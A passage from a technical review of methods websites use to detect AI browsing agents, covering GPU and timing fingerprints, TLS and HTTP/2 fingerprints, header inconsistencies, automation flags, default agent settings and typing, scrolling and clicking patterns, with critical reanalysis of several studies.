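Picasso can recognise an emulator, a program that imitates another device. A real iPhone and an emulated one drew clearly different pictures even with identical software. But Picasso cannot prevent an attacker from forwarding its challenge to a real iPhone and sending back the phone's answer.

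### Telling identical chips apart

While Picasso recognises kinds of device, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) tried to recognise individual devices, even when their hardware and software were nominally the same. A graphics chip contains many small processors, called execution units, and tiny manufacturing differences make some slightly faster than others.

A script can't time these units directly, so DrawnApart has the chip draw several points at once, with a slow calculation for one point and an immediate result for the others. The drawing finishes only when the slow calculation does, so the total time mostly reflects the speed of the unit that handled that point. Repeating this with the slow calculation at different points gives a list of times, which a trained classifier compares with earlier lists from known devices.

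The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups of near-identical machines. The table gives the best result for five of the groups.

| Devices | Number | Correctly identified | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-3470 desktops | 10 | 93.0% | 10.0% |
| Intel i5-4590 desktops | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Intel i5-10500 desktops with Nvidia graphics | 10 | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Apple Mac mini M1 | 4 | 73.1% | 25.0% |
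| Samsung Galaxy S20 phones | 6 | 92.7% | 16.7% |

To check that the hardware was responsible, the team swapped the hard drives of two desktops, and the classifier still identified both computers correctly. When they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the classifier identified each computer as the other.

These were favourable conditions, with idle machines and up to about 500 recordings of each device for training. The team also collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. Given only one earlier collection from each device, DrawnApart picked the right device 5.4% of the time, compared with 0.05% by chance. That is far too low to identify a device by itself, but Laor and colleagues found that combining DrawnApart with other fingerprints made it possible to track people for longer.

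Recognising one chip may be of little use for cloud agents. A provider can run many customers' tasks on the same server and move a customer to another server the next day. If the server has no graphics chip, the browser draws in software, so there are no execution units to compare.

### Updates, restarts and coarser clocks

Timing profiles go out of date when browser makers change their software. Laor and colleagues trained a classifier on Chrome 80, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on Chrome 81. Training it on both versions restored the accuracy. Restarts were harder to deal with. Accuracy on the i5-3470 desktops was only 50.3% after a reboot, because some machines' fingerprints changed every time they restarted.

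Just-in-time compilation adds noise as well as information. An engine usually compiles code only after running it for a while, so the same program can be slow at first and fast later. Other open pages and programs also compete for the processor. Mowery and colleagues saw large variations even on otherwise idle computers, along with a few impossible readings of minus one millisecond.

Browser makers then made the clocks themselves less precise. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which a web page could measure very small differences in time to infer the contents of memory it was not allowed to read. Since version 91, Chrome has limited its clock to 100-microsecond steps, according to Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions*. The limit is 5 microseconds if the page is cross-origin isolated, meaning that it loads material from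 other sites only if those sites allow it. A site that wants to fingerprint its visitors can therefore get the finer clock by isolating its own pages.

W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2021), the web standard for these clocks, has the same 100-microsecond limit but lets browsers choose a coarser one. MDN, a reference site for web developers, lists a default of 1 millisecond for Firefox 60, or 100 milliseconds when the browser's optional fingerprinting protection is on. Firefox's current source code, hosted on Searchfox, includes a test for limits of 100 and 5 microseconds. Chrome's figures matter most for Chromium-based agents.

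Coarser browser clocks stopped at least one method, which timed 1,000 requests for random numbers to find small differences between processors' clocks. When Laor and colleagues repeated it in Chrome, every reading was either zero or 5 microseconds, apart from some added randomness, and gave no information about the computer.

Clock rounding affects longer tests less. If a task takes 0.4 milliseconds and the clock moves in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, rounding can change the result by 25%. If the script repeats the task 1,000 times and measures the total, rounding can change the total by only 0.025%. However, a longer test may slow the page or finish after the visitor has left.

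*CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024), a manuscript that appeared online in October 2026, describes a script that needs only a millisecond clock. The script alternates heavy calculation with rest, which makes the processor speed up and slow down, and repeatedly times a fixed task of about ten milliseconds. The best model was 95% accurate at classifying whether two recordings came from the same device, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 225 devices supplied more than one recording, and Swift did not test the effect of background load or compare devices of the same model.

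The 95% may also rest on only 40 pairs of recordings. Swift set aside 9,448 pairs for the evaluation and processed them in batches of 64, which leaves 40 in the last batch. The accuracy, precision and recall of all three neural networks are exactly what a score on 40 pairs would produce, which suggests that the reported results cover only that batch.

### Cloud browsers and users' own machines

No published study appears to have tried timing profiles, virtual-machine tests, Picasso or DrawnApart on AI browsing agents. Fayolle and colleagues left graphics and processor tests to future work. We can therefore only infer how well these methods would work on agents from experiments on other software, and most of those experiments are several years old.

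These methods look most promising for telling a cloud browser from one running on a laptop. Browser Use would make a good test case because it can run in either place. A site could compare the two setups to see whether virtualisation or software rendering distinguished them. The site could start with the name the browser reports for its graphics hardware, which requires no timing, and use a drawing challenge to check whether someone had altered that name.

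Even a clear result would be better evidence of the type of machine than of the product. Two companies that rent the same kind of server and install the same version of Chromium could return identical drawings. Picasso's match with PhantomJS was informative partly because few people used that browser for ordinary visits.

An agent running on the user's own computer is much harder to identify from hardware. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, the local agents and the human visitors used the same two Intel laptops, so even a perfect hardware test could not have distinguished the agents from the humans.

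People also use virtual machines. Many employees work on a virtual desktop, where the browser runs on a company server and only the picture reaches their screen. A site that treated every virtual machine as an agent would block them. A physical device may also have nobody in front of it. Laor and colleagues ran their phone tests on real Samsung handsets that they controlled remotely through Samsung's test laboratory. An agent provider could do the same with ordinary computers, at a higher cost, and its visits would pass a test for virtualisation.

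## What can a site learn from the connection before any script runs?

A server can record how a client opened its encrypted connection and which headers it sent, even if the client is a page fetcher that never runs scripts. These records are good evidence of which networking software opened the connection, but agents and people often use the same software.

### The ClientHello, field by field

A TLS fingerprint summarises a message called the ClientHello. The client sends it unencrypted because the two sides have not yet agreed on a key. Two common fingerprint formats, JA3 and JA4, condense it in different ways.

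| Field | What the client lists | JA3 | JA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | TLS versions it can use | One older version field | Newest version offered |
| Cipher suites | Encryption methods, preferred first | In the order sent | Number, and a hash of the sorted list |
| Extensions | Optional features | In the order sent | Number, and a hash of the sorted list |
| Supported groups | Methods for agreeing on a secret key | In the order sent | Left out |
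| Point formats | Ways to write points on an elliptic curve | In the order sent | Left out |
| Signature algorithms | Ways for the server to prove its identity | Left out | In the order sent |
| Server name | The site it wants to reach | Presence only | Presence only |
| ALPN | Web protocols it can use next | Presence only | First choice |

JA3, the older format, joins its five fields into one line of text and hashes the line. This worked well until 2023, when Chrome began to shuffle its extensions on each connection so that servers would not come to depend on a fixed order. Sixteen extensions can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, so one copy of Chrome now produces a new JA3 value on almost every connection. Fingerproxy, an open-source server program that computes both fingerprints, lists this as a known issue with JA3 and suggests sorting the extensions. JA4 sorts them, so the same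 set of extensions gives the same result in any order.

A typical JA4 value from a person's Chrome is `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd`. The `t` stands for TCP, the older of two ways to carry web traffic, and `13` for TLS 1.3. The `d` means the client named the site it wanted. The `15` and `16` are the numbers of cipher suites and extensions it offered, and `h2` means its first choice of protocol was HTTP/2. The second part is a hash of the sorted cipher suites, and the third is a hash of the sorted extensions and the signature algorithms.

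Sorting the ciphers also removes a clue about whether the machine's processor has special instructions for AES, a common encryption method. Chromium lists AES first on processors that have them, and ChaCha20, another method, first on those that don't. Some servers take this order into account when they choose the cipher.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded such choices for six agents, including Browser Use, Skyvern and Microsoft's open-source AutoGen, running each one 30 times on a seven-page test site. The paper credits the cipher with helping to separate Browser Use and Skyvern from the rest, but both settled on the same one, a form of AES. Moving an agent to a different kind of processor could also change the result. The cipher is therefore evidence about the host machine, and it would identify an agent only if that agent always ran on the same kind of host.

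The supported groups, which JA4 leaves out, can show how old a browser version is. Kang and colleagues explain that Chrome 131 replaced an experimental method called Kyber768 with its standardised successor in November 2024. A visitor that claims to be a current Chrome but still offers Kyber768 is probably running older software.

### Why one TLS fingerprint fits many programs

Most programs use an existing encryption library, such as NSS in Firefox or BoringSSL in Chromium. Any program that uses the same library with the same settings sends the same ClientHello, whether it is Chrome, Edge or an agent's browser. Programs can also copy a browser's ClientHello on purpose, and the Go library uTLS exists partly for this.

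Fayolle and colleagues found 21 JA4 values among people's browsers, simple download programs, automation tools and AI agents. Agents running on the researchers' laptops mostly had the same values as Chrome used by a person, while cloud agents often had different ones.

| Software | Connections | Connections with a JA4 value also seen from a person's Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 124 | 124 |
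| Skyvern (cloud) | 206 | 107 |
| Browser Use (ordinary cloud mode) | 128 | 0 |
| ChatGPT Agent (cloud) | 65 | 0 |

Claude for Chrome could hardly have done otherwise, because Chrome opens its connections. TLS fingerprinting cannot distinguish such an extension from its user.

One browser can also have several JA4 values. Chrome produced three in 20 human visits. One reason is that Chrome sometimes uses QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, and then offers a different list. Another is that a browser can resume a session from a recent visit to the site, which adds an extension called `pre_shared_key`.

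Skyvern's apparently unique value comes from session resumption. Its 99 other connections had the same fingerprint as ordinary Chrome over TCP, plus the extension used to resume a session. A person who returned to the site in Chrome over TCP would probably send the same 17 extensions. Nobody in Fayolle and colleagues' data happened to do so, although people did resume sessions over QUIC. The extra extension is therefore better evidence of a return visit than of Skyvern. Kang and colleagues saw the same hash from Skyvern and treated its 17 extensions, one more than the other agents usually sent, as a distinctive feature. Huginn Proxy, another fingerprinting program, offers a "stable" version of JA4 that leaves out short-lived extensions.

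Browser Use's difference looks more informative. Its cloud browsers identified themselves as Chrome 144 but sent an extension called `application_settings` where a person's Chrome 144 sent one numbered 17613. That number appears to belong to a newer version of the same feature. If so, Browser Use's connections resembled those of an older Chrome or a program imitating one. This signal reflects how the software is implemented, though an update could quickly remove it.

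ChatGPT Agent's connections were the most unusual. All 65 offered 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, although the browser was Chromium. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that OpenAI wanted to support older websites. A separate program in OpenAI's cloud may instead have received the browser's traffic and opened its own connection to the site. The agent also offered an option called `encrypt_then_mac`, which favours this second explanation because the download programs curl, wget and Scrapy offered it and none of the other browsers did.

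When curl and wget visited a site behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, the researchers' server recorded Cloudflare's TLS fingerprint instead of theirs. A site that uses a relay service therefore needs the service to pass on the visitor's original fingerprint. Some company networks and antivirus programs also decrypt and re-encrypt their users' traffic, so the site may see an unfamiliar fingerprint even when the visitor is a person using a browser.

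The numbers in a JA4 value are easy to misread. At one point, Kang and colleagues attributed 39% of the HTTP/2 sessions from Operator, an OpenAI agent, to Firefox. Their reasoning was that the sessions' values began with `t13d2812h2` and that Firefox offers 28 extensions. But the 28 in a JA4 value like this is the number of ciphers. ChatGPT Agent's value in the other study also begins with `t13d2812h2`, while Firefox's values over TCP begin with `t13d1717h2`, so the Operator sessions were probably not Firefox.

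Older web crawlers are far easier to recognise from the connection. Kang and colleagues tested Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch, which use general-purpose networking libraries instead of a browser. None used HTTP/2. Scrapy and Nutch each had one JA3 value across all 30 sessions, and Heritrix had two.

### HTTP/2 settings and priorities

Once the connection is encrypted, most browsers and servers use HTTP/2, which carries many requests at the same time. The client begins with a set of technical settings, and their values vary between programs. A format devised at the internet company Akamai joins these settings with three other details. Fingerproxy's documentation gives this example from curl:

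`3:100;4:10485760;2:0|1048510465|0|m,s,a,p`

The first part contains three numbered settings. Setting 3 allows 100 simultaneous streams, and setting 4 lets the server send about 10 megabytes on one stream before it must wait. Setting 2 stops the server from sending files the client hasn't requested. The next number raises the data limit for the whole connection. The zero means curl sent no separate priority messages. The letters give the order of four special headers: method, scheme, authority (the site's name) and path.

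When Chromium opens an HTTP/2 connection, it raises the connection's flow-control limit by 15,663,105 bytes, and in its requests it puts the `:authority` field before `:scheme`. A site can use these two details to detect curl when it sends Chrome's user-agent string. They don't distinguish agents, because all six in Kang and colleagues' study had Chromium's values for both.

Stream priorities varied more. Each HTTP/2 request has its own stream, and the client numbers its streams 1, 3, 5 and so on. Under the original standard, the client could give each stream a weight from 1 to 256 to tell the server which files it needed most. On stream 5, Browser Use had a weight of 220, Claude and Gemini almost always had 256, and Skyvern most often had 110. Kang and colleagues suggest that 220 came from a slightly different build of Chrome or an operating system setting.

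A simpler explanation is that the agents were requesting different files. Chromium gives each request a weight of 256, 220, 183, 147 or 110, depending on its urgency. A page gets 256, and a script that the page needs early gets 220. Stream 5 is the third request on a connection, so its weight depends on which file the browser requested third. That can change with the page's design, the files the browser has already stored, and whether the agent opens a new connection for each page. The weight of 220 distinguished Browser Use from Claude and Gemini on this test site, but another site would have to check whether it does so on its own pages. Recent versions of Chrome have also largely stopped sending these weights, because a newer standard puts priorities in a header.

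### Headers that contradict each other

Chromium browsers report their brand and version to scripts and also send them in headers called client hints, so a site can compare them with the User-Agent string before any script runs. In Kang and colleagues' data, the hints and the string did not match in 93% of AutoGen's requests. The string usually named Microsoft Edge, while the hints named HeadlessChrome, a form of Chrome that runs without a visible window, evidently because someone had changed the string but not the hints.

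Sec-Fetch headers describe why the browser is making a request. `Sec-Fetch-Dest` gives the kind of item requested, such as a document or an image, and `Sec-Fetch-Mode` gives the kind of request. `Sec-Fetch-Site` shows how the requested address relates to the page that caused the request, and `Sec-Fetch-User` marks navigation that a user started. Scripts on a page cannot set these headers, but automation software that controls the browser can.

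Suppose a person types an airline's address, and the page that opens contains the airline's logo. The browser should send two requests with these values:

| Header | Request for the page | Request for the logo | Impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sec-Fetch-Dest` | `document` | `image` | `image` |
| `Sec-Fetch-Mode` | `navigate` | `no-cors` | `no-cors` |
| `Sec-Fetch-Site` | `none` | `same-origin` | `none` |

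The values in the last column contradict each other. `image` and `no-cors` describe a picture embedded in a page, but `none` means that no page caused the request, as when someone types an address. A developer could produce this combination by copying the headers of a page request into every request.

Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use broke their Sec-Fetch rules in 89% of its requests. That makes it stand out in their test, but ordinary browsers can break some of these rules too. One rule flags any page navigation without `Sec-Fetch-User`, on the assumption that users start all navigations, but a script can send a visitor to another page without a click, and an ordinary browser then leaves the header out. Another rule flags requests in `cors` mode that name a destination, but browsers routinely load web fonts this way. The 89% therefore includes both real contradictions and header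 combinations that a person's browser can produce. A site that enforced all of these rules could block people on its own pages.

### Did the agents really shuffle their headers?

Header order has long been a useful clue because programs assemble their requests differently. According to LRZ, a computing centre near Munich, each browser has a fixed order that users cannot change in its settings. Yet almost every page request in Kang and colleagues' study had a different order. Five of the agents each made 210 page requests, one per page in each run, and each produced between 206 and 209 different orders. AutoGen produced 199 in 200 requests.

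The agents probably don't rearrange headers according to the user's intent and the task, although the researchers infer that they do. Chromium's networking code, not the language model, writes the headers. It would also be odd for six products to share such unusual behaviour.

The recording software may have caused the shuffling. Kang and colleagues wrote their server in the programming language Go, whose standard web library stores headers in a map. Go deliberately varies the order in which a program reads a map's contents. ddo (2017), in *proposal*, pointed this out when asking Go's developers for a way to control header order. A request with 12 headers has about 479 million possible orders, so even an imperfect shuffle would make nearly every request's header order look unique. Later that year, shanemhansen (2017), in *proposal*, asked the developers to record the original order, partly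 to help detect bots. The developers closed the request without adopting it.

This is only a possibility. The server also used Fingerproxy's code, which keeps the original HTTP/2 header message, according to pkg.go.dev's *metadata* (2024), and a program could recover the true order from that message. Kang and colleagues describe human visitors' headers as stable. If that included their order, it would count against the explanation, but the published counts of different orders cover only the six agents. Sending the same request repeatedly from an ordinary Chrome browser would settle the question, because if the order still changed each time, the server was responsible.

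### When agents from different companies look alike

Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same network fingerprints. A classifier that used only TLS and HTTP/2 features never correctly identified Gemini, and neither did one that used only headers. The researchers suggest the three may share infrastructure or underlying components.

The component shared by Claude and Gemini may have been the researchers' own setup. Kang and colleagues used the two companies' computer-use models, which developers normally connect to a browser they supply. If both models controlled the same version of Chromium on the same kind of machine, their connections would match even if the companies shared no components.

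How the researchers ran Claude also explains why it looked so different in the two studies. Kang and colleagues ran it in headless Chrome without the usual language header, an obvious sign of automation. Fayolle and colleagues tested the extension in a normal Chrome window, where it had the same TLS fingerprints as a person using the browser. A site that identified Claude only by the fingerprint from the first study would miss the extension.

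To protect their privacy, the 30 human participants all used one of the researchers' own laptops, so their behaviour could vary but their connections came from a single computer. The network results therefore show that the agents differed from that laptop, but not whether they would differ from most people's devices.

### The browser that never fetches the icon

A site can sometimes detect automation from its ordinary server log alone. Browsers usually download a site's favicon, the small icon on a tab, but a program without a visible window doesn't need one. In *Shy Guys*, Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) combined this difference with checks on the User-Agent string. They collected 4,594,072 requests from several websites, including two that existed only to attract bots.

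Browsers store a favicon after the first visit, so a returning person may not request it again. To get around this, the researchers changed the icon's address every day on a university learning site. They compared the number of IP addresses that fetched the icon with the number that submitted coursework, which required a login. Over 11 days the two counts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.87. That supports using icon requests to roughly count people, but the correlation doesn't prove that the same people were in both groups.

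The other checks flag a visitor whose User-Agent string contains a known bot's name, lacks the usual opening "Mozilla/5.0" or gives a browser version that has been obsolete for at least two years. Many bots fail these checks. One string naming Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP appeared in 93,610 requests and probably came from a security scanner.

Van Boxem and colleagues measured accuracy using the learning site as the source of human requests and a bot-attracting site as the source of automated ones. Their method caught 67.6% of the bot requests and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the human ones. Existing lists of bot names and addresses caught between 8.4% and 18.1% of the bot requests, with almost no false alarms. On the bot-attracting site, 264 of 3,185 IP addresses (8%) had fetched the favicon.

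The false positive rate is hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers selected the human visitors partly with the favicon method itself, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. Students may also have newer browsers than the general public, and the check for obsolete versions would flag anyone with an old phone. Van Boxem and colleagues recommend giving flagged visitors a further test instead of blocking them immediately.

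The study did not include AI agents that operate browsers. Agents in headless Chrome might well not request the site's icon, so the method could detect some of them with little effort. An agent running as an extension in a person's own Chrome would probably escape detection, because Chrome would fetch the icon as usual.

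## What traces do automation tools and agent products leave in the page?

A script on the page can check whether the browser reports that it is automated, read settings that an agent's makers chose, and record how the visitor enters text, clicks and scrolls. If an agent works in a person's ordinary browser window, these actions are usually the best evidence of its presence.

### The automation flag and headless browsers

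The best-known mark of automation is `navigator.webdriver`, a property that any script can read. It is named after WebDriver, the web standard for controlling a browser by program, and is true when the browser declares that a program is in control. Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed adding it to Chromium because web developers were already guessing at automation in "various non-obvious ways", and the flag would give a "co-operating" browser a standard way to tell them. The flag was meant to let a page behave differently under automation. Mozilla's *Bug 1169290*, the note that accompanied Firefox's version, warns that it is not a fool-proof way to detect automation.

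Whether `navigator.webdriver` is set depends on how somebody started the browser. According to MDN's *Navigator*, Chrome sets the flag when it starts with an automation option or in headless mode, and Firefox sets it when its remote-control component is on. Other ways of controlling a browser may leave it off. For example, jdescottes pointed out in *DevTools remote-debugging should enable navigator.webdriver* that people can automate Firefox through its developer tools without setting the flag. Setting it there would also mark the browsers of developers who were only testing a site on a phone as automated.

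Many websites read the flag anyway. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, sent browsers controlled by Playwright to 10,000 popular sites and logged which properties the sites' scripts read. Of the 7,944 sites with usable data, 34% read the flag, which is true in every Playwright-controlled browser. About 46% looked for at least one property whose only use is detecting automation. Nearly a third still checked for PhantomJS, whose developers stopped work on it years ago.

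Far fewer sites turned the browsers away. They refused 7.2% of visits from Chromium with a visible window, even though the flag was true there too, and 15.2% of visits from headless Chromium. The headless version includes the word "HeadlessChrome" in its User-Agent string and client hints. Gundelach and colleagues revisited the sites that had refused only headless Chromium, this time sending the ordinary version's headers. Of the 784 sites that responded, 75% let the browser in, so most of the extra refusals were reactions to the name in the headers. Sites refused Firefox about equally often with and without a window.

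Neither mark helps much in detecting an extension such as Claude for Chrome. The user starts Chrome normally, without the options that set the flag, and the browser has a window, so its headers do not contain "HeadlessChrome". Dedicated agentic browsers can look just as ordinary. Cirlig and Abu Daula (2025), who work for the bot-protection vendor HUMAN Security, found in *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* that both products sent Chrome's User-Agent string and gave "Google Chrome" as their brand in the client hints. Another vendor, DataDome, argues more broadly in *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* that browser makers can no longer be assumed to follow the norm of self-declaration. DataDome profits if that is true, but the findings on Atlas and Comet do fit its claim.

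### Default settings of agent products

An agent's makers must choose a screen size, time zone and set of fonts for any browser they host, and they often give every customer the same ones. The table lists some values that researchers and one vendor observed, with the most likely source of each.

| Product | What the page could read | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Screen of 1280 × 960 pixels | OpenAI's browser settings |
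| ChatGPT Agent | 13 processor cores | Host machine |
| Manus | Screen of 1280 × 1100 pixels, UTC time zone, no installed fonts | Meta's system setup |
| Manus | 6 processor cores, 4 GB of memory | Host machine |
| Skyvern | Screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels | Skyvern's software |
| Skyvern (cloud) | 32 processor cores | Host machine |
| Comet on Windows | The font Gill Sans | Comet's software |
| Atlas | None of Chrome's Google speech voices | Atlas's software |

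The ChatGPT Agent values are the best supported. Fayolle and colleagues in France and Wang and colleagues in California recorded the same screen size and number of cores on separate websites with different scripts, so a fault in one team's script is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues saw seven different fingerprints from ChatGPT Agent during their tests, but the screen size and core count were the same in all of them. The values could still change at any time, because OpenAI controls the browser and can update it without notice.

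Manus was also easy to recognise. In about 97% of its visits it reported a Linux system, and it also reported a touch screen that could register ten fingers at once, which is strange for a rented server. Its time zone and missing fonts are less strange, since a server doesn't need to show its location or display documents for anyone to read.

The Comet and Atlas entries come from comparisons with other browsers. On Wang and colleagues' Windows laptop, Comet reported the font Gill Sans, while Claude for Chrome and Browser Use did not. An ordinary person's browser would also report Gill Sans if they had installed it. The Atlas observation comes from a single vendor's test. Chrome offers web pages a list of Google voices for reading text aloud, and Cirlig and Abu Daula found that Comet kept this list but Atlas did not. They say this is not a robust signal, but it could still be useful because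 Wang and colleagues collected identical fingerprints from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on a Mac.

Some traces appear only while the agent is working, whereas a missing voice or an extra font is there even when a person is using the browser. Comet's agent runs as a hidden extension that highlights items on the page, draws progress indicators and blocks the user's clicks, and these additions are visible in the page's structure. Atlas controls the page from a separate process and injects no scripts, but when its agent takes over a tab, Atlas fetches the site's favicon for a preview in its side panel. Cirlig and Abu Daula found that this background request had "ChatGPT Atlas" in its User-Agent string, although the browser's own requests did not.

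Permissions and cookies also differ by product. A page can check whether it has permission to use features such as the camera or location. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, most of these checks returned "denied" in Browser Use and failed altogether in ChatGPT Agent. Browser Use also started each visit without cookies by default, while ChatGPT Agent kept its cookies between sessions, as a returning visitor's browser would.

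### The V-score

To compare such marks, Fayolle and colleagues defined a V-score for each value. It multiplies how constant the value is within one tool by how rare it is elsewhere:

*V* = *P*(value | this tool) × [1 − *P*(value | all other visitors)]

ChatGPT Agent made 65 visits, all with a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels. None of the other 1,305 visits with browser readings had that screen size. The score is therefore (65/65) × (1 − 0/1,305) = 1, the highest possible.

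All of Skyvern's visits also reported the same screen size, 1920 × 1080 pixels, but that size was far less rare. The size's score of 0.396 implies that about 60% of the other visits reported it too. Skyvern's count of 32 processor cores scored 0.996 because hardly any other visit reported that number.

The score also depends on how researchers divide visitors into tools. Fayolle and colleagues counted Crawl4AI's ordinary mode and its two disguised modes as three tools with 50 visits each. Crawl4AI's screen size of 1080 × 600 pixels scored 0.924, although apparently no other product had it. For each mode, 100 of the 1,320 visits from other tools came from the other two modes, and 1 − 100/1,320 is 0.924.

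Only 40 of the visits came from people, all using the researchers' own two laptops. A score of 1 for 1280 × 960 pixels means no other visitor in the experiment had that screen size. It doesn't show how many people elsewhere use that size, which was once a common setting on squarish monitors. The screen size combined with an unusual core count would be much better evidence than the screen size alone.

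### Marks of the software and marks of the machine

A value should stay the same across computers if it comes from the software and change if it comes from the host. Testing this requires data from the same product on several machines. Among the products in the table, the two studies together provide such data only for Skyvern.

Wang and colleagues ran Skyvern on a MacBook and a Linux desktop, and Fayolle and colleagues used a later version through Skyvern's cloud service. Skyvern reported a 1920 × 1080 screen every time, although the other agents on the MacBook reported 1440 × 900. On the MacBook, it also reported a New York time zone, while the other agents reported Los Angeles. These values evidently come from Skyvern's settings. However, Skyvern seems to have reported the MacBook's real core count of eight, as the other agents did, and it reported 32 in the cloud.

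The 32-core count is a more distinctive sign of Skyvern than the screen size, but it is less durable. A site that looked for 32 cores would miss everyone who ran Skyvern at home, and it would have to start again if the company rented different servers. The screen size would probably stay the same after such a move, but it is one of the most common in the world. No single core count would identify Browser Use's cloud browsers, which reported anything from 2 to 64 cores.

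Every local agent in Fayolle and colleagues' tests reported eight cores, which likewise belonged to the researchers' laptops. A classifier that learned to associate that number with Claude for Chrome could therefore be wrong about other customers.

### How text gets into a field

Even an agent using an ordinary browser has to get text into forms. For each letter a person types, the browser sends the page a `keydown` event when the key goes down, an `input` event when the text changes and a `keyup` event when the key comes up. A `change` event follows when the person leaves the field. Pasting produces a `paste` event and a single `input` event, however long the text. A program can also set the field's contents directly, so the text appears without any key presses.

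Wang and colleagues found all of these methods among seven agents. In the table, the gap is the average time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

| Visitor | How text arrives | Gap (ms) | Key held down (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.58 |
| Atlas | Triggers a paste by program | – | – |
| Comet | Triggers a paste by program, on Windows after Ctrl+A | – | 2.97 |
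| Claude for Chrome | Sets the text directly, or types if told to | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Skyvern | Sets all but the last 20 characters, then types those | 9.52 | 11.33 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.31 | 10.19 |
| Manus | Types | 1.39 | 52.92 |
| People | Mostly type | 120.43 | 97.48 |

The people typed more slowly and with far more variable timing, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. The agents that typed did so with almost perfectly regular timing. Manus held each key for about 53 milliseconds, which is fairly close to the human figure, but the standard deviation was only half a millisecond.

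ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V to paste even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. The paste worked, so the browser was probably running on Linux.

Smaller differences in how agents fill in forms also help identify them. Browser Use clears each field before filling it, which produces an extra `change` event. On a flight-booking form, it generated about twice as many of these events as the other agents. Manus pressed Delete before it began to type. Skyvern sometimes typed a phrase, deleted it all and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because the model had generated several versions. People used Delete and Backspace about as often as Manus and Skyvern did, so where deletions occur is more useful than how many there are.

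None of these input methods proves that an agent is present, because people also paste addresses and password managers fill in whole fields at once. An agent's method can also change with its instructions. When Wang and colleagues told all the agents to type one forum reply without pasting, only Claude for Chrome changed its method.

The software around the model affects text entry even more. The Claude and ChatGPT models that Kang and colleagues tested with computer-use tools both entered text one character at a time. In the consumer products that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude set the text directly and ChatGPT Agent pasted it. Skyvern's typing also differed between the studies, as Kang and colleagues saw it submit an email address with almost no key presses, while the version that Wang and colleagues examined would have typed at least the last 20 characters. A site's record of how Skyvern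 types may therefore apply only to one version or setting.

### Why 18 milliseconds became 5.31

Browser Use is open source, so Wang and colleagues could compare its typing code with the keystroke timing recorded in the page. The code sends a key press through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, waits 1 millisecond, sends the release, and waits 18 milliseconds before the next key. The page recorded an average hold of 10.19 milliseconds and an average gap of 5.31 milliseconds.

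The researchers attribute this to events waiting in a queue. The code and the page run in separate processes, and the page's process, called the renderer, also has to update the text and redraw the field. Suppose the code sends a press at 0 milliseconds and the release at 1, but the renderer is busy drawing the new letter until 10. The page then receives the release at 10, as if someone had held the key for 10 milliseconds. The next press still arrives at 19, so the gap shrinks from 18 milliseconds to 9.

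This explains the longer hold and most, but not all, of the shorter gap. The code allows 19 milliseconds per key, so a 10.19-millisecond hold should leave a gap of 8.81 milliseconds, 3.5 more than the page recorded. Queueing can shorten the total only if the first keys are delayed more than the last ones. In a ten-letter field, an initial delay of about 32 milliseconds would be enough to explain the difference, and many of the test's fields were short. In a 300-letter forum reply, the delay would have to exceed a second. Perhaps short fields dominated the average, or the agent sometimes used a different piece of code.

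A site that wanted to recognise Browser Use by its typing rhythm would therefore do better to time the running product than to copy numbers from its source code. The rhythm depends mostly on the software, but the timings might still shift on a slower computer or a more complicated page, because the renderer would take longer to draw each letter.

### Scrolling and clicking

People scroll through a page gradually, but all seven agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the item they needed in zero milliseconds and landed at the same few positions on every visit, which suggests that they located the item from the page's code. Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several shorter steps, as an agent might if it had to check a new screenshot after each one. Browser Use did both. On average, ChatGPT Agent's scrolls covered more distance and took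 longer than people's.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, looked more closely at input from a single combination of software, recording 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The mouse button stayed down for less than 2 milliseconds per click, compared with about 110 for people. The page scrolled, but no session contained a `wheel` event, which a browser sends when someone turns a mouse wheel or swipes a trackpad.

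Choudhary and colleagues had expected the pauses while the model reasons to be the best clue. They designed four measures of this pattern of waiting and then acting in a burst, but their classifier identified every agent session without them. They concluded that the clues came from the way Playwright produces clicks and scrolls, not from the model's reasoning. Their human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, who had no reason to scroll or type. The click times are therefore comparable, but the recordings can't be used to estimate how often real visitors scroll without a wheel, for example by dragging the scroll bar or pressing the space bar.

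### Did the pointer move or jump?

Published accounts of pointer movement seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues saw no continuous movement from any agent. Each click produced one `mousemove` event at the target, and the mouse button was pressed and released immediately afterward. But Kang and colleagues measured pointer paths of more than 150 pixels for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on a page with an email field and a button, which they described as actual movement between clicks.

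Both results can be right, because path length is the sum of the distances between recorded positions, and a pointer that jumps from one position to another still adds to that sum. Suppose an agent clicks a field at position (200, 300) and then a button at (320, 390). The distance is √(120² + 90²), or 150 pixels, whether the pointer moves there in a straight line or jumps there at once.

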